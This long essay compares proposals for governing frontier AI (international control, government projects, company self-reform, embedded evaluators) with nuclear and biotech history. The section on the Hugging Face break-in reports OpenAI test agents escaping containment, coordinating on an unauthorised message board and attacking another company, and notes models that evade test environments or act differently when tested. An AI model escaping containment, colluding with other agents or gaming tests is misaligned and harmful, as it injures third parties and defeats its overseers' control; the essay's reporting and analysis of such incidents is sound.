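The American plan looked like a bad deal to Moscow. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to surveyors, hand its atomic industry to a body in which it could expect to be outvoted, and give up its veto and its own bomb programme. The United States would meanwhile keep its bombs, and its scientists would still know how to make more. In December the UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested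 its first bomb in August 1949.

Scholars who draw lessons from this for AI disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works of this kind. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, also blames the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Baruch's changes made refusal easier, but they may not have caused it. Stalin might well have refused Lilienthal's version too, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already supplied much of the design.

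### From uranium to chips

Lilienthal's group could design a system of control because a bomb needs a rare material that is very hard to process. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip. Few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Under a direct translation of the 1946 report, an international authority would own the largest data centres and do all frontier training. Companies could build smaller models under licence, but a very large training run by anyone else would break the agreement, whatever the model was for.

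Few people propose going that far. Hatz describes a paper in which Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control, but admit that countries would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that it has no modern precedent. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, is milder. Its member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out.

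The best-known proposal is an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence. This agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how companies released their systems. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority planned in 1946. It sends inspectors to check countries' accounts of their nuclear material, but the countries own the plants. If it finds a serious violation, it can only report it to the Security Council and cut off its help. Lilienthal's group thought that inspecting nationally owned plants would fail.

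It has worked better than they feared, largely because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue this treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

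Counting chips is also less reliable than counting uranium. Physicists could reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needed only to a limited extent. AI companies keep finding ways to train the same model with less computing power, which Anthropic's "compute multiplier" measures. If the multiplier doubles, a training run at the legal limit can produce a model that once needed twice the limit. Treaty members would have to lower the threshold regularly and agree on each change.

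Some people want to prohibit the most advanced systems. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely". Supporters of a treaty to forbid this accept that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. In July 2026 more than a dozen Nobel laureates in Rome signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that they and the scientists and religious leaders meeting with them urged world leaders to halt both arms races. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, as saying in November that Congress must pause advanced AI development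 and ban superintelligence.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI companies' own employees make a much less definite request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a text of only a few sentences published on 28 July 2026. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories say that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together.

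A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories are still a small minority of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's.

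The letter doesn't mention the bomb, but some of the people who signed it did. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI systems that build better AI systems to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists had gone ahead with their test although they thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere, and he feared that a race with China would lead to similar risks. Zhao overstates the history, because although some physicists worried in 1942 that a bomb might set off a reaction in the air, mainly in its nitrogen, their calculations had convinced them by the time of the Trinity test that it would not. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, so the bomb's makers arguably behaved more responsibly than his comparison suggests.

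The letter does not say what the tools would be either. They would presumably include a way to measure how much AI research AI systems are doing, and a way for one country to check that another's data centres are not training something forbidden. American companies also have a legal problem that only the government can solve. Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, as Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both noted when they signed the letter.

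The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects objections to the letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the chief executives: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories would answer that a company that stops alone falls behind, but this is truer of a long halt than a short one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that July's break-in at Hugging Face, an AI firm hacked by OpenAI's agents, forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Other critics suspect big companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller ones out. Even if that is true of some signatories, the rules could still be good, depending on whether they apply to small firms or only to the largest training runs.

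Nate Soares, who also works at Scher's institute, has the opposite complaint, that the letter is too gentle when experts are arguing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is modest or overwhelming. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he writes, the authorities would close it at once. Thezvi defends the letter's vagueness because it allowed people with very different fears to sign. The vagueness clearly helped to get a chief executive and an anonymous engineer onto the same list, but it also means that a government could fund a few studies and claim to have done what the signatories asked.

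Ten days after the letter appeared, *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) made the comparison explicit. Michael Posner, who teaches ethics at New York University, wrote that the atomic scientists could see science moving faster than society's ability to set limits, but "felt impotent, lacking the power or authority to impose such limits". This supports government control, because if the people who understand a danger can't restrain it, someone with authority must. The description fits most of the letter's signatories well but fits Amodei badly, since he can set limits for his own company and lacks authority only over the others. Posner's account of how the project began is also slightly oversimplified. He presents the Einstein–Szilard letter as a plan for winning the Second World War, but Einstein signed it a month before the war started.

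Not all politicians have agreed that governments must take charge. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to set up a pacing framework themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They argued that such coordination was likely to be the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their statement and a request from AI workers for the government to arrange a slowdown came within six weeks of each other.

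### Would China see a trap?

The economist Christian Catalini asked about the letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Chinese officials also have reason to ask why they should accept a freeze that would keep American companies ahead. By most accounts those companies lead, though the size of the lead is disputed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the events of 1946 that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it makes one country's technical advantage permanent. Statements by some of the letter's signatories might confirm the suspicion that this is the aim. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, for example, supported pacing but wrote that the United States should "maintain its edge in AI".

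There are several replies. An agreement could apply the same limit to everyone, with inspectors in California as well as Shenzhen, whereas Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs during the transition. If the limit stopped the leader but let others catch up, the lead would shrink instead of becoming permanent. O'Keefe's plan offers a share of the benefits to countries that join, although a club of advanced states that controls the supply of chips could still look like a cartel to countries outside it. And if superintelligence is likely to escape its makers' control, a lead in building it is little advantage. Only people who already believe in that danger will accept this last reply, and both the American and Chinese governments would have to accept it.

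The two governments have begun with an easier step, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders were to take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen the following week. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted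 to keep America's lead.

None of this limits what either country may build or gives either the right to inspect the other. It is much more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. A hotline can stop an accident turning into a war and give officials practice in dealing with each other, which Baruch and Gromyko hardly had, but it does not control a technology.

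### The case for a government project

The best-known argument for a government project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligent AI at OpenAI, predicted that the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that leaving superintelligence to a start-up would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thought the government need not nationalise the AI companies, which might instead work with it much as defence contractors do, while their best researchers moved to a secure site.

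His case rests on three claims. Private companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies. Only people who answer to a military chain of command and an elected president should control a technology that might decide a war. And if America had a secure lead, it could give up part of that lead to work on safety, which several companies racing each other cannot do. The safety claim gives someone who fears AI a reason to support a project that would build it faster, but it assumes that the project would actually give up some of its lead. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos instead worked harder than ever to have a bomb ready that summer.

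In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of its recommendations. War on the Rocks quotes its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as people across almost all kinds of mental work. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI firms priority in obtaining supplies. Companies would still build the systems, with government money, whereas in General Groves's Manhattan Project the Army owned the plants and everything they produced.

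Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and his department used similar language on social media that spring. The department has some claim to the name because it inherited the wartime laboratories, but in practice it was offering land and power. In July it chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge, for private data centres.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models on the data, and use them to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. The order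 calls for AI that helps scientists, not for the government to build general intelligence or take over a frontier AI company, so most objections to a race for superintelligence don't apply to it.

A government project need not be a race. Salon's *Why we need a "Manhattan Project" for A.I. safety* (2023) proposed an international "San Francisco Project", bigger than the original, in which governments would pay the best researchers to work out how to build AI safely. The proposal calls for the money and urgency of the 1940s without an enemy, although the enemy was a large part of the reason Roosevelt funded the Manhattan Project.

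### Objections to racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to, because the race becomes more dangerous the more power is at stake. A country would race because it believes superintelligence would give it decisive military power. But if that is true and its rivals know it, they have a strong reason to attack before it finishes. Both sides will also hurry, which makes them more likely to lose control of what they build. And a government that succeeded could use the same power against its own citizens.

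Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back provided the other does too. Axios instead calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A simple example with invented scores shows why this matters. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. Each scores 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. A country that holds back while the other races scores 0. A country that races alone scores 7, because it gains power but may lose control of its own system. If the chance that the other holds back is *p*, then:

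- Holding back is worth 10*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is 4 + 3*p*.

Holding back is better when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent, so inspections that raise each country's confidence above that level would be enough to end the race. But if racing while the other country holds back is worth 12, because the winner is confident of keeping control, then racing is worth 4 + 8*p*. That is always more than 10*p*, the value of holding back. Confidence in the other side is no longer enough, and an agreement must also penalise cheating. Baruch's demand for punishments makes sense if he thought he was in the second situation, while Lilienthal's group relied more on early warning.

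Supporters of a project can reply that Katzke and Futerman have underestimated the value of winning, or that China's leaders don't share their fear of losing control. Either reply might be right, but an American who makes the first has to be fairly confident that the winner could control a superintelligent system. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment said there was not yet a plan for doing so.

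Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a more practical objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They doubt that China would do nothing while America built a huge project to dominate it. A data centre on that scale would be easy to see from space and hard to defend. They expect what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power deters the other's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. They would combine this deterrence with stronger domestic industry and measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

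The idea comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could attack without being destroyed, but it is harder to apply. Nuclear deterrence had to prevent missile launches, which everyone would notice. Here a government would have to judge from outside when a rival's research had become intolerable, and a mistake could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. The objection to government projects also applies to private ones. If China would sabotage a federal laboratory on the verge of superintelligence, it would presumably sabotage Meta's data centres too. Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, warned in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that the whole industry probably had to change course.

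Eric Ross rejects the atomic bomb project as a model for AI in *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published by Common Dreams. He sees the original project as a warning about science in the service of the state. He argues that its secrecy bred fear and weakened democracy, that the danger from Germany had largely passed before the work sped up, and that there is no world war today to justify a new project. He wants a global effort to put the development of technology under democratic rather than military control.

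Ross is right that Germany had given up any serious attempt at a bomb by then, but the Allies didn't learn this until late 1944. A defender of the project could say that they acted reasonably on what they knew. But anyone who uses this defence while proposing a new race has to accept that a country can race for years against an opponent who has already stopped. Ross's alternative is also incomplete, because he doesn't explain how to bring China into his global effort, and Baruch failed because of the same kind of difficulty.

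### Public law or security clearances

The choice between the two demands also affects who can find out what AI developers are doing. Under government control at its best, a legislature passes a law in public, an agency publishes its standards and grants licences, inspectors report what they find, and a company that disagrees can go to court. Amodei has proposed a body like the Federal Aviation Administration that could test models and block a dangerous release, and Demis Hassabis wants one that reviews models before launch. OpenAI also accepts, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Voters could judge such an agency by its record, as they judge aviation regulators.

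Governments can also control AI without much public law. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the Trump administration spent the early summer of 2026 restricting some models and releasing others "with few rules or transparency". Two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks under export controls. Developers also let US intelligence agencies examine new models before release, but TVW describes this as a voluntary partnership, and intelligence agencies rarely publish their findings. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed the July letter but warned that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. An international authority could have the same fault if nobody outside it could check its work.

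A government project would be secret by design, since preventing theft is one of the main reasons for having one. Researchers would need security clearances, and the government could end a career by withdrawing one, as it did to Oppenheimer in 1954. Coxon withheld some of Anthropic's figures because of a confidentiality agreement. In a classified project, he could have gone to prison for publishing them, and officials might have treated much of the rest of his warning as secret too. Many of the atomic scientists lobbied for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 because it put civilians in charge, but it still made information about bomb design secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

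Supporters can answer that a secret project would at least have an elected president at the top, whom voters can remove and Congress can impeach. War on the Rocks points out that AI executives have no such mandate. But Congress cannot supervise a programme it does not know about. In 1943 a Senate committee on war spending, chaired by Harry Truman, began asking about the vast plant at Hanford. The Secretary of War asked Truman to drop the matter, and he agreed. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

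## The view that AI companies must reform themselves

Company reform means changes that AI companies make themselves, such as stricter safety rules, outside evaluators, boards with the power to intervene, and protection for staff who speak out. Its main attraction is speed. An AI company can change how it tests a model within a week, while governments took until 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force.

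The people closest to the work usually notice a problem first, and they know what to change. A legislator has to learn what a training run is before she can write a rule about one, and by then the engineers may be training models differently. Company reform also doesn't rule out later laws, and a legislature can more easily require a practice that companies have already tried.

*AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, a September 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety. Its first reason is that China has responded to calls for an AI slowdown much as the Soviet Union responded to the Baruch Plan. Its second is that nuclear work had accidents even under state control. The first reason is stronger against treaties than against national laws, since Congress passed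 the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima. The second depends on what caused the accidents at Los Alamos.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Physicists at Los Alamos had to find out how much plutonium, in what arrangement, would sustain a chain reaction, a point called criticality. They placed neutron-reflecting bricks around a plutonium core by hand, one at a time, which brought it closer to criticality, and counted the neutrons coming out. They then plotted one divided by the count against the number of bricks. The line fell towards zero as the assembly approached criticality, so they could estimate how many more bricks it would take, but dropping a brick could cause an accident.

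On the evening of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, who was 24, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a core, with only a security guard present. The counters showed that one more brick would take the assembly past criticality. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile. He took the stack apart by hand and died of radiation sickness 25 days later. In response, the laboratory set up a committee to review such experiments. The new safety rules required at least two participants, two instruments with audible warnings, and an emergency plan.

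Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin showed colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He lowered a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the core, which would go critical if the half-sphere closed completely. Spacers were meant to keep a gap, but Slotin had removed them and was using a screwdriver instead, as he had done many times before. The screwdriver slipped, and the people in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin threw the half-sphere off and died nine days later. Seven other people were watching, so the rule about numbers had not helped.

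Los Alamos then stopped doing these experiments by hand. Staff operated the equipment by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away, where a slip could no longer kill them. No treaty or law required the change, which supports the case for company reform. But the laboratory made it only after a second death, because its first set of rules still relied on an expert being careful.

The accidents that killed Daghlian and Slotin don't show that regulation fails, because they happened under something closer to self-regulation. The Army owned Los Alamos, but no independent regulator inspected the experiments, and the scientists largely set their own rules.

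### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident at an AI company can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's move away from non-profit control, counts more than 17,000 separate actions over the weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Daghlian and Slotin, by contrast, knew at once what had happened in their accidents.

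OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, from the non-profits METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI. In August they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test, but METR thought the attack had more to do with finding out how the scoring worked than with stealing the answers. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

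Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's employees made decisions at every stage. They chose how to test a model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do when they found agents coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. A company can change all of these without waiting for a law. The change closest to the one at Los Alamos would be to test such agents on machines with no internet connection, so that safety didn't depend on software to contain them.

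But the physicists had a better idea of how close they were to danger. Daghlian's instruments warned him about the last brick, but OpenAI had no comparable measure of how close its agents were to breaking out. Even afterwards, the investigators struggled to understand what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said the field lacked good ways to oversee many agents working together.

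### Atmospheric ignition

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, the Hungarian-born physicist Edward Teller, raised the possibility that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to doubt this, but Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project.

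To settle the question, the physicists had to compare how fast hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gain is greater. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, and that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to the temperatures where the margin was narrowest. Still, they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

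There is only weak evidence for the claim, repeated in many accounts, that Compton had set a limit of three in a million for the chance of destroying the world. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In his 1956 memoir, Compton said that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no number. When the figure reappeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s, Bethe replied that ignition was impossible and that probability had nothing to do with it.

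The surviving calculation could not have produced Buck's figure. It compares heating with cooling, so the result is a margin of safety. To turn that into a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake, as even very good physicists can. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

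Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that AI experts should be as disciplined as the atomic scientists were, investigating a possible catastrophe thoroughly without treating its severity as evidence that it is likely. The article applies this standard to Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The demand is reasonable, but discipline alone doesn't provide a method, and the physicists already had a theory of heat and radiation to work with.

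### A "Compton constant" for AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked companies for such a number in May 2025. He told the *Guardian* that anyone building superintelligence should calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability of losing control of it, and not just say they felt good about their systems. He hoped that if several companies published figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules. The *Guardian* gave Compton's limit as one in three million, about nine times stricter than Buck's version.

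Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 per cent. He and three MIT colleagues had used four games as simplified models of a weaker AI system supervising a stronger one. With the same gap in strength between the two systems, the supervisor succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debate but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code. The chance of success therefore depends greatly on which game best resembles supervising a superintelligent system, and nobody knows which one does.

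Repeated testing can put a limit on the estimated chance that an agent fails in a single run, but Compton's supposed limit was for the whole project. Suppose a company tests an agent a million times, in independent and realistic trials, and never loses control of it. The company can then be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure in one run is below about three in a million, which matches Buck's figure. But if the chance really were three in a million per run, the company would have a 95 per cent chance of losing control at least once over a million uses.

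The tests would also have to resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to tell from test results how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that the results become less reliable as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Companies could still publish their estimates and the assumptions behind them, so that outsiders could see where they disagree, but the results should not be trusted as much as the nitrogen calculation.

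### The scientists who paused

Molecular biologists offer a more encouraging precedent than the atomic scientists. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on those that inserted DNA from viruses, especially viruses that cause tumours in animals. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

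About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume the experiments. They matched precautions to risk. Biologists could do the safest work in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments yet. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules in 1976.

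Asilomar shows that researchers can stop before an accident, which the atomic scientists never did as a group. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and relatively few laboratories could do the work. Most of those laboratories depended on public grants, so the institutes could enforce the rules by withholding money. Berg and his colleagues also had no investors waiting for a product. Genentech, the first major company founded on the new methods, opened in 1976, and the rules did not legally bind private firms.

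The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was already building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings in 1976 because it was not satisfied that biologists should decide the matter for everyone else.

In January 2017, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI, also at Asilomar, and published 23 principles, one of which was that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis signed them, but nobody agreed to stop any experiments. Berg's letter had been easier to comply with because it named the experiments scientists should put off.

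### What the companies promised

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies would bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access comparable to an employee's.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of their work.
3. Governments would cooperate internationally.

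Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company could carry out the other two steps alone.

Ordinary evaluators test a model the company supplies, often shortly before release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can also watch training, follow decisions and talk to staff. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety promises, which evaluators who see only the finished model usually can't do. Amodei also said embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

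On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

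The accord has no legal force, although some states have passed laws that require audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards together. The text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

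Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, has called for AI to have many layers of safeguards, like those that protect aircraft and nuclear power stations. But companies in those industries don't decide alone how many layers are enough.

### Whether promises survive competition

Critics of company reform have a good example in Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate. The rewrite dropped that unconditional pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

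Anthropic argued in its defence that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole company, and it may be right. But the new condition makes the promise apply mainly when a company is far ahead and can easily wait, even though companies are most likely to cut corners in a close race. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition and none had a clear lead, none would have to pause.

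The company could also answer that it had replaced a promise it might not keep with promises it could keep. Its new policy committed it to publishing reports on the risks of its models and plans for reducing those risks. Changing the policy is more honest than keeping a pledge that executives no longer believe in. The change also confirms what the critics say about competition, and it gives outsiders good reason to ask which other commitments would change if a rival pulled ahead.

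An industry can reform itself if one company's accident would hurt all the others. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends following the example of American nuclear power companies. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from different companies to inspect one another's plants. Executives saw how their plants compared, and poor ratings could raise a company's insurance costs.

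Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute had greatly improved safety but depended on a government regulator in the background. The institute complained for years to managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, who did little. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Companies that sign the White House Accord can inspect and embarrass one another, but no federal agency backs the accord with the power to close a data centre when a company ignores the results.

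### What they have done since October

The companies at first disputed how much evaluators could say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

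By 15 October, Anthropic had kept much of its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

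Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is more awkward. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

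OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, Altman had promised "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall well short of that promise.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits on access or publication | Source |
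|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto over findings; METR can publicly question redactions | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Reuters |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | thezvi |
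| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally | thezvi |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | thezvi |

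Even these terms improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI now cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when the company declines to confirm something.

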